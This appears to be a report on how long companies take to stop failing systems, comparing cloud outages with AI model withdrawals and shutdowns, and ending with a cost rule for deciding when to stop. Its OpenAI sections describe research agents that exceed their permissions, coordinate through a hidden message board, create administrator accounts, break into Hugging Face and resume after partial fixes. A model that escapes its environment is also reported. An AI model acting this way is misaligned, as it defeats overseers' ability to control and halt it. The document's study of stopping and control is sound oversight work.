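Facebook had a more extreme version of the access problem on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to check the capacity of the company's global network, but it disconnected all of the company's data centres. A safety tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

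Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) explains why recovery was slow. Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working. The company had to send people to the buildings, where tight security delayed them and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify even with physical access.

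An automatic safeguard made Facebook's outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites give the rest of the internet the information needed to find its services, and each site was designed to withdraw that information if it lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but when the whole network failed, every site withdrew the information at once. Facebook's services became unreachable even though the servers that held its addresses were still working. Designs that halt an AI system when a signal stops, such as Nitzberg's suggestion for chips, carry the same risk, because a fault in the signal would halt everything that depended on it.

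A control is most dependable when it shares as little as possible with the system it controls, but keeping the two separate takes work. Cloudflare secures its own systems with its own products, so an outage could block the staff trying to end it. In a 2026 follow-up, also called *Code Orange*, Cloudflare reports that it has built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. More than 200 staff practised using the new routes on 7 April 2026, but the company has not reported how long the staff took.

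During an outage at Meta, the scheduler that starts programs on the company's servers could not start itself (@Scale, 2026). Engineers successfully used a recovery tool that could launch programs without a working scheduler, and it helped that they had tested the tool beforehand.

### Should a stop order go everywhere at once?

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then. That is an average of about 100,000 a minute, though the true rate must have varied as machines came online.

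Withdrawing the faulty update protected machines that had not yet received it. Many affected machines kept crashing before they could download the correction, which was sent over the same connection as the update. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a manual workaround. Its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal.

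CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. This should greatly limit the damage from faults that appear immediately. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines, a problem caught there would have crashed about 80,000 devices instead of eight million. Cloudflare now also releases most of its configuration changes gradually, using software that monitors for problems and reverses the changes if necessary.

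A stop order sent through a staged release system is slow. Suppose a company releases changes in four stages and waits 15 minutes between them. The last servers then receive each change 45 minutes after the first. That delay is acceptable for a new feature, but it would let a runaway system keep running on some servers for another 45 minutes. Automatic reversal could also undo the halt, because halting a service makes its requests fail, and software that watches for failed requests might treat the failures as a fault.

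An emergency stop needs a faster route than ordinary changes, but Cloudflare's outage shows how much damage an untested command can do on such a route. Staff could reduce this risk by regularly testing the stop on a small part of the live system, and on every kind of target it is meant for. In an emergency, they could then send it everywhere at once with some confidence.

### Restarting

In several of these incidents, stopping the system took less time than restoring it. Jay Parikh of Facebook told AIwire that in the company's drills, taking a region down is quite fast but putting it back together is much harder.

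| Incident | Until the fix or stop was in place | Until service returned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Not published | About 6 hours |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines within ten days of the withdrawal |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Google's overheated machines, July 2026 | 2 hours 50 minutes after the VMware high-temperature alerts | 9½ hours after those alerts |

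Cloudflare was the exception because its servers had kept running and could handle requests normally once the faulty setting was gone. At Google in June 2025, copies of Service Control in the larger regions restarted at the same time and overwhelmed the database they all needed, so engineers had to slow the restart. Google counted most regions as recovered only at 12:48 Pacific time, about 80 minutes after the red button had taken effect.

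Facebook faced a similar danger in 2021, when power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Raising it again suddenly could have damaged electrical equipment or caused new crashes. The company credits its storm drills with preparing staff to bring services back gradually, although it had never rehearsed losing the whole network.

The AI developer OpenAI also had trouble lifting a pause in the automatic system that divides computing capacity among its models (OpenAI, 2026). A *circuit breaker*, a safeguard that interrupts operations when something seems wrong, had paused part of this system. During the pause, other software kept adding changes to the queue based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released on 4 March 2026, all the queued changes ran at once, taking many of the programs that serve the models offline at the same time. API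 requests failed or slowed down from about 4:26 to 4:56 p.m. Pacific time, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand.

The pause had stopped actions from running, but software had kept requesting them. The wholesaler would have the same problem if it paused its scheduler while the agents kept writing orders. Every wrong order would be sent when the scheduler resumed, perhaps after the engineer had gone home. OpenAI plans to prevent large batches from running after a long pause and to make the state of its circuit breakers easier to see.

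### When the control itself breaks

Cloud companies and operators of AI agents may want a control to behave in opposite ways when it breaks. After the June outage, Google decided to make Service Control *fail open*, so that requests go through if one of its checks stops working. Cloudflare now chooses between failing open and failing closed for each service, depending on whether reduced service is better than none, as it is for most websites.

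If a company's agents reach their tools through a gateway that fails open, a gateway crash leaves the agents running and removes the means of stopping them. A gateway that fails closed halts every agent when it crashes, including those doing useful work. The wholesaler could set the rule by type of action, so that its agents could still read stock files while the gateway was down but could not place orders.

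## How long have AI developers taken to stop their own models?

AI developers have published much less about halting their models than cloud companies have about their outages. Four cases have public timelines detailed enough to compare. OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and xAI corrected its chatbot Grok that July. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down a family of research models after agents running on them broke into Hugging Face. The times range from about an hour to ten days or more, but much of that range comes from differences in when timing starts and what counts as stopped.

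### Two corrections in 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, staff watched the feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they did not want to destabilise the service.

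The correction was complete about five days after the release began, and the rollback took about one of those days. An earlier prompt edit reduced the fault but did not eliminate it.

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI traced the fault to an update in the code that feeds posts to the bot, rather than the model itself, and reported that the update had been active for 16 hours. The stop time was probably a little shorter, because it is measured from the first harmful post rather than from the update.

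Neither company had to withdraw its model from every customer, because OpenAI could return to an earlier version and xAI could repair the code around the model. The first full withdrawal, with nothing equivalent to replace the model, came the following year.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told the US government. On Friday 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from both models.

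Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm, so the stop time has to be measured from the first demand to stop. The two sides disagree about when that demand came. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes an Anthropic source as saying that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, that the government had shown no sign of concern before the warning. In their account, Anthropic could either fix the flaw or remove the models.

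The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. with both models still available, while the company disputed that the flaw was serious. The written order is a firmer starting point. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts its arrival at 5:21 p.m., and both news accounts roughly agree. The evening then went as follows:

| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event | Time since the written order |
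|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | By the Anthropic source's account, the government calls and sets a 90-minute deadline | 4 h 21 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. (00:50 UTC) | Anthropic announces on its status page that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | An outside user can still reach Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. (01:26 UTC) | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
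| Just before 9:58 p.m. | The same user gets a last answer from Fable 5 through the API | 4 h 37 min |
| 9:59 p.m. (01:59 UTC) | The API refuses that user's next request | 4 h 38 min |

The time of the status notice comes from a copy on IsDown, a site that collects such notices (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The copy is marked 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, with no time zone. The time is most likely in UTC, because the same page dates the start of the incident to 12 June, and it was still 12 June in America at 12:50 a.m. UTC.

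### When did Fable 5 stop answering?

Anthropic wrote its notice as if the suspension had already happened. A customer who took 8:50 p.m. as the cut-off would have been wrong by more than an hour.

The better evidence comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he noted at 9:01 p.m. that Fable 5 still worked in Anthropic's app and coding tool. He then ran a script that sent the model a one-word greeting through the API about once a minute. The 36th answer arrived at 9:57:59 p.m. and the 37th request failed at 9:59:00, so that account lost access at some point in those 61 seconds.

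This simple test shows how little a status notice can establish by itself. Anthropic must have decided on the suspension before announcing it, so the notice sets an upper limit on the decision time. It sets no upper limit on the cut-off time, because the servers may go on accepting requests after the announcement. In other cases, a company might cut off access before publishing a notice.

Together, the notice and the script give limits for both intervals, with the written order treated as the alert:

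decision time ≤ 8:50 p.m. − 5:21 p.m. = 3 h 29 min

execution time ≥ 9:58 p.m. − 8:50 p.m. ≈ 1 h 8 min

The second line assumes that Anthropic had given its internal order by the time it posted the notice. Anthropic does not explain the gap in either of its statements about the withdrawal. Its engineers may have needed the hour to change a very large service safely, or the company may have chosen a later time so that customers could prepare. If the engineers could not have done it in less than an hour, the 90-minute deadline left Anthropic less than half an hour to decide.

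Willison tested one account, one route and one of the two models. As the trials with deleted Google keys showed, one refused request is weak evidence that every server has stopped accepting requests. But the error message listed Fable 5 as unavailable and recommended another model, Opus 4.8, so somebody had prepared it for the withdrawal and the refusal was not a random failure. Axios reports that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., and Herrera and Nolan give the same hour for both models, which fits Willison's result.

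The other routes are harder to date. Amazon resells Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service, and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The notice shows that Amazon had received the request by 9:26 p.m., but not that it had revoked access. Pingoru still listed the incident as ongoing 70 minutes later, although that may only mean that the models remained unavailable.

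GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its announcement of Fable 5, saying it had suspended the model throughout its Copilot coding assistant. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* contains a similar notice about a service that relays requests to many companies' models. Neither company gave a clock time. If Fable 5 still worked through either service after 9:59 p.m., the last customer lost access later than Willison did. A few people running the same script against each reseller would have settled this with little effort, but they would have had to start before the cut-off.

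### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

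A narrow stop depends on information the operator has already collected. Anthropic could tell its models apart, so it left all the others running. But by its own estimate it had hundreds of millions of customers, and asking them for their nationality would have taken far longer than an evening.

Keeping the other models available also limited what the withdrawal could stop. A customer's agent that depended on Fable 5 would have failed at 9:59 p.m. unless its software could switch to another model, such as Opus 4.8, in which case it could have continued the same task with the same credentials. That was acceptable in June because the government objected to the capabilities of two particular models, but it would not have been if the problem had been an agent's task.

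The models were unavailable for much longer than it took to withdraw them. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, almost 19 days after the cut-off. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for those companies' platforms to be ready. Anthropic spent these weeks negotiating with the government and training an improved filter to block the reported bypass, so the delay does not show how long a restart takes.

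### OpenAI's research models: the warnings from May onward

OpenAI's July 2026 case involved real harmful actions, so it has a stop time in the full sense, but it did not involve a public product. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, inside its own research environment with some safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the customer version. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products.

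OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains a chronology, often to the minute. Staff had several warnings before the alert that led to the shutdown:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared software repository and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
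| 5 July | After the repository had failed under heavy use, responders found that somebody had gained an administrator's control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the repository's accounts | Responders investigated and began stopping the evaluation |

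The measures of 5 July were a partial and temporary stop. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about, and rebuilding the repository also erased the agents' messages. Revoking credentials removed one means of access but did not halt the system that was looking for others. OpenAI then ran the evaluations again with the same research model, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt repository came online, its agents were back on the internet.

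OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response to the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or its importance, although another team had seen it in late May. The company also concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

The detection time depends heavily on what counts as the first harmful action. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days and seven hours after the earliest confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Measured from the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI lists for 26 May, at 18:24 UTC, the detection time is almost 54 days.

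Both figures are calculated as if the alert of 19 July were the first that mattered, but responders had already received one on 27 June and considered stopping the run. If the June alert is counted, detecting the conduct that began in May took at most about a month, and much of the delay after that was time spent deciding. OpenAI's responders did more than the staff who watched Citigroup's alerts in 2022, because they investigated the activity and connected it to the right evaluation.

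Hugging Face's security team, not OpenAI, detected and stopped the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, 2026). The worst of it took place between 11 and 13 July. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks. The alert on 19 July concerned this later activity, and OpenAI's staff connected it to Hugging Face only the next day, when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The evaluation that caused the incident therefore kept running at OpenAI for about six days after Hugging Face had contained its part.

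### From the alert to the last checkpoint

Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, the agents extended their access inside OpenAI's network. Most of this interval was probably decision time, since staff first had to find out what the alert meant. The interval understates the stop time even for the evaluation, because it ends when responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI does not give the minute when the last run ended.

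The responders then shut down six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, all in the first hours of 20 July. An agent had created one of these accounts at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Until then, any agent still active could have kept using it.

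On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had already used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator control of the repository. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not cancelled their access, and a stop order that named only the main research model would not have covered the agents now using it.

Also on 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It first cut off all outbound network access for workloads in the affected research environment and later removed the repository from that environment. These measures applied to every workload there, whether or not anyone had listed it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, outside researchers identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Finding and halting that many agents one at a time would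 have been slow.

Stopping the models themselves took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of internal research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. But OpenAI also says that all training and inference related to the main research model, and to models derived from it, ended on 25 July. It does not explain why the dates differ. Staff may not have counted the derived models as part of the family, or their earlier report may have been wrong.

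On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. The next day it shut down another *checkpoint* (a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training) from the same family. A developer may run several checkpoints at once, and this one had received little traffic, which may be why staff had overlooked it. The public statement could have been accurate, since it concerned the prototype, but a reader would probably not have guessed that a close relative was still running.

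The time from the alert to the stop therefore depends on what counts as stopping. Responders had begun to end the evaluation runs in less than six hours. The reported shutdown of the family came after about four days, the end of training and inference for the main model after six, and the discovery of the last copy known to have been found after ten. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this last checkpoint did any harm in those ten days, but staff who did not know it was running could not have been watching it closely.

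The dates after 19 July come from OpenAI's own account. The company commissioned an outside review from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but Forlini reports that the review covered only 7 to 13 July. The reviewers examined what the agents did, not how quickly the company halted them.

OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations throughout the company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if staff do not respond to an alert, in addition to its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. These plans suggest that responders in July had no single control for finding and halting evaluations across the company.

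### The times compared

The table gives more than one duration for most cases, because each has several defensible start and end points. Where a company published only dates, the duration is approximate.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Release begins | Previous version fully restored | About 5 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Rollback begins | Previous version fully restored | About 24 hours | OpenAI |
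| Grok, July 2025 | Faulty update goes live | Update no longer active | 16 hours | xAI |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Government's call | API refuses one user | About 9 hours | Axios; Willison |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Written order | API refuses one user | 4 h 38 min | Anthropic; Willison |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Status notice | API refuses one user | 1 h 9 min | IsDown; Willison |
| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | First confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's data | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 8½ days | OpenAI |
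| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | Alert of 19 July | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5 h 34 min | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | Alert of 19 July | Evaluation blocked, 20 July | 12 to 36 hours | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | Alert of 19 July | Family's workloads reported shut down, by 23 July | About 4 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | Alert of 19 July | Training and inference of the main model end, 25 July | About 6 days | OpenAI |
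| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | Alert of 19 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | About 10 days | OpenAI |

Anthropic took hours and OpenAI took days, but they were attempting different kinds of stop, so these times don't show that Anthropic can stop a model faster. Anthropic cut off customers' access to two models, which did not require ending every copy, and nobody outside the company could see whether copies were still running on its own servers. OpenAI was trying to end every copy, including unfinished versions and models derived from the one at fault. The difference in time is consistent with the idea that ending every copy is the hardest kind of stop, though two cases are only weak support for it.

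An internal shutdown should be easier in some ways. OpenAI controlled the research environment, had no paying customers to warn and did not need a reseller to act. But a research model may exist in many versions that different teams have started for different purposes, whereas a commercial model has a name and a known list of access routes. OpenAI discovered a checkpoint late because its shutdown had not covered every version, and a faster off switch would not have prevented that.

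All the durations in the table are longer than the 45 minutes Knight Capital took to stop its router. The comparison is less fair to Anthropic, which doubted that there was anything dangerous to stop, than to OpenAI, whose agents were breaking into computer systems. The five and a half hours OpenAI took after the alert were a small part of its delay, because the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems more than a week earlier.

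Neither company has given the time at which it ordered the stop, so nobody can exactly separate the time spent deciding from the time spent carrying out the decision. The best end point in the table comes from Willison, a customer who happened to record it out of curiosity on a Friday night.

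## Why do people hesitate to stop a system, and how long does the decision take?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each took hours to begin a stop after a demand or an alert. They probably spent much of that time deciding. Decision time can be measured like any other interval if someone records when the alert arrived and when someone gave the order to stop.

A decision not to stop the system complicates the measurement. If staff examine a true alert and choose to carry on, the decision time keeps growing until someone orders a stop, so a ten-minute discussion with the wrong outcome can add weeks to it. A useful log would record when each alert reached someone able to act, when that person first made a decision, and when anyone ordered a stop.

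### The evaluation that OpenAI left running

The alert of 27 June 2026 was for a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders who traced it to an ExploitGym run also found that agents were using the shared software repository to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons or say how long they took to decide.

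One possible reason is that the test was of hacking skills, so staff would have expected it to produce signs of hacking. Once they had traced the alarm to a known test, they may have felt they had explained it, even though they had not established whether the activity was acceptable. They also did not know that agents had gained an administrator's control of the repository the day before. Responders did not discover this until 5 July.

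The staff probably let the run continue because they thought the risk was small, rather than because they had much to lose by stopping it. The run served no customers, and OpenAI could have repeated it later. The decision took about 22 days, measured from this alert to 19 July, when responders began stopping the evaluation. If taking the repository offline on 5 July counts as a stop, it took about eight days.

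Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the June alert among several warnings that the company failed to act on. The criticism is fair, but the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

### Starting again after 5 July

When the repository failed in July, OpenAI halted the activity for a time, and the most important decision was when to restart. The security team removed a shared credential, blocked the route by which agents had become administrators, and restricted the requests they could send. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations, which it uses to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release. There was some sign that the repairs had worked, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed on 6 July, but about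 35 hours later an agent got through.

OpenAI had treated the incident as a software weakness. If the people leading the response had known about the agents' message board, they would have considered closing one route a poor reason to run the same model again.

The company applied a stricter test to another internal model, built for very long tasks. OpenAI had paused access to that model after it broke out of its restricted environment to post its work on the public site GitHub, despite instructions to post only to Slack. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When they replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. Staff judged the remainder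 to be of low severity before they restored limited access. This was much better evidence for a restart because it concerned what the model would do next, not just whether an old route was closed.

### Each side's reasons in June

Both sides of the dispute over Fable 5 accepted that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much this mattered.

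Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials, Axios reports. Officials considered Anthropic's newest models more dangerous than anything else on the market. They were baffled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not take a model down to deal with a known weakness, since he had likened the dangers of the company's technology to a nuclear bomb. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

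The government also had less trust in Anthropic by then. Herrera and Nolan write that it had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about Fable 5. If both accounts are true, the company was weighing the demand without knowing one of the reasons for it.

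Anthropic thought the bypass was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if such a finding were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could release a new one. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, and Amodei asked for more time and information during three calls.

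Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, supported Anthropic's reading. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Her opinion matters, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

Sources on the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to resolve the problem. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was that the issue was not real, so it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused.

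Anthropic may well have been right about the bypass, but its financial interest made it hard to persuade officials. Herrera and Nolan note that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and that it had filed to list its shares. Officials could not easily tell whether its objection was technically sound or commercially motivated. The later settlement does not show whether Anthropic was right. Anthropic built a better filter and the government lifted its controls, which could have happened whether the flaw was serious or minor.

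Anthropic announced the suspension 7 hours and 50 minutes after the 1 p.m. call. The delay could also be measured from an earlier point, because Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass before raising it with the White House on Thursday 11 June. The government took about a day after hearing from Amazon to issue its written order on Friday. Some of Friday's delay came from reaching Amodei. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for him at around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that the company had offered other senior leaders in the meantime. A deputy whom both sides recognised as having authority to withdraw a model could have saved most of that time.

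### Why waiting is tempting

The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* offers a more general explanation, starting from the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, which the board reversed under pressure. Stopping a system harms particular people whose opinion the decision-maker cares about, such as customers and shareholders, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of disaster, is spread over everyone. The reason for stopping is also new and easy to doubt, unlike the familiar reasons for carrying on.

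A successful stop may leave no proof that it was necessary. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that launching in cold weather was dangerous. Small delays also add up. NASA later left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a hurricane approached. Moving it would have set back the schedule, and managers kept rereading the forecasts until it was too late.

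In all of the essay's examples, people waited too long, so the examples cannot show how often waiting is a mistake. They are more like the June case, in which Anthropic had a great deal to lose, than OpenAI's decision of 27 June, when OpenAI would have lost little by stopping.

### What a stop costs

The most obvious harm is to customers who lose a service they rely on. Nolan reports that, according to the British member of parliament Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off. The harm depends on what they were using it for. A researcher can usually wait a day for a summary, but a hospital may not be able to wait for a staff rota.

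Stopping an agent can interrupt it halfway through a task, a problem that chatbots mostly do not have. Suppose the furniture wholesaler halts its restocking agent just after it has ordered 200 chairs and just before it has recorded the order. When the agent restarts, it finds no record and orders another 200. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by having the agent log each order before placing it and check with the supplier after any interruption. Pausing an agent with its notes intact is also less disruptive than ending it, if the agent is harmless while paused.

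Stopping a model may also cause other services that depend on it to fail. If the wholesaler's website uses the same model to answer customers' questions, withdrawing the model because of faulty orders also takes down the help service. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one.

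The person deciding whether to halt a system rarely knows how long the stop will last. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the cost and the delays to its research as significant. Halting one evaluation in June would have cost far less, but it might not have prevented what followed.

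Customers may also lose confidence that the service will stay available. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that lasting restrictions would be bad news for American technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can shut off any infrastructure they control. But both men were reacting mostly to the government's power over the models. A company that pauses its own service for an hour and explains why would probably lose much less trust.

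### Falling back to an older model

A stop is less disruptive when customers have a fallback. If an older model can do 80 per cent of the work, they lose roughly a fifth of what they would lose without it, plus whatever they lose in switching. In June, for example, Fable 5's users could turn to Opus 4.8.

How much a fallback to an older model helps depends on preparation. The customer's software has to work with the older model, which may respond differently to the same instructions, and the developer needs enough spare servers to take the extra traffic. Both are easier to check before an emergency than during one. A fallback is little help for tasks that only the newer model can do.

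The replacement system also has to be free of the fault that prompted the stop. The previous version of GPT-4o met this condition in 2025, but an older model would not help if the problem were a stolen credential or the task itself.

Customers need to know when they are using the fallback so they can check its work more carefully. In Fable 5's first days, Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests because of national security concerns. After users objected, the company agreed to tell them when it downgraded their requests, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

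### A rule for deciding

A simple rule puts these considerations together:

stop when p × h × t > C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, h is the harm per hour if it is, t is the number of hours needed to check the alarm, and C is the loss from stopping. If staff keep the system running while they investigate, they lose h × t if the alarm is true and nothing if it is false, for an expected loss of p × h × t. If they stop at once, they lose C.

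Suppose the wholesaler receives an alert about its restocking agent. Wrong orders would cost $20,000 an hour, checking the orders would take two hours, and stopping the agent would cost $5,000 in late deliveries and extra work. The expected cost of waiting equals the cost of stopping when p, the probability that the orders are wrong, is $5,000 ÷ ($20,000 × 2), or 12.5 per cent. If the wholesaler could fall back on an older ordering program, stopping might cost only $1,000, which would lower the threshold to 2.5 per cent.

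| Chance that the alarm is true | Average loss from waiting two hours | No fallback (C = $5,000) | With fallback (C = $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 5% | $2,000 | Carry on | Stop |
| 12.5% | $5,000 | Break-even | Stop |
| 25% | $10,000 | Stop | Stop |
| 50% | $20,000 | Stop | Stop |

At the 12.5 per cent threshold, stopping would be reasonable even though seven out of eight stops would be false alarms. An engineer whose manager judges each stop by how it turned out will face criticism for seven out of eight stops, and will learn to wait before ordering one.

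Staff can also misuse the rule by underestimating t. Suppose p is 25 per cent and the engineer always believes that another 15 minutes will settle the question. The average loss from waiting 15 minutes is $1,250, less than the $5,000 cost of stopping, so under the rule the engineer should wait. If the engineer makes the same estimate eight times, two hours pass and the average loss reaches $10,000, twice the cost of stopping. A fixed deadline for the decision prevents these repeated extensions.

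The rule makes OpenAI's choice of 27 June look doubtful even on mild assumptions. Suppose that pausing the run would have cost $50,000, that agents loose in the network could do $1 million of harm a day, and that a full investigation would have taken a day. Staff should then have paused the run if they thought the chance of a real problem was above 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but pausing a test run costs little when it has no customers.

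It helps less with the June dispute, because the two sides' estimates of h differed so much. Anthropic estimated that the additional harm was close to zero, since other models could do the same things, while officials feared a threat to national security. Sharing the evidence sooner would have done more to settle the question than a better estimate of C.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily and can be compensated with money. But some harm is sudden and permanent, such as the publication of private medical records. If one more action could cause such harm, an hourly average is misleading, and staff may need to stop the system even when the alarm is very unlikely to be true.

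Staff may also have little idea how large h is. Suppose a true alarm has a 90 per cent chance of meaning $2,000 of harm an hour and a 10 per cent chance of meaning $1 million, for an average of $101,800 an hour. With p at 5 per cent and two hours to investigate, the average loss from waiting is $10,180, which is more than the wholesaler's $5,000 cost of stopping. An engineer who used only the more likely figure of $2,000 would estimate the loss at $200 and keep the system running.

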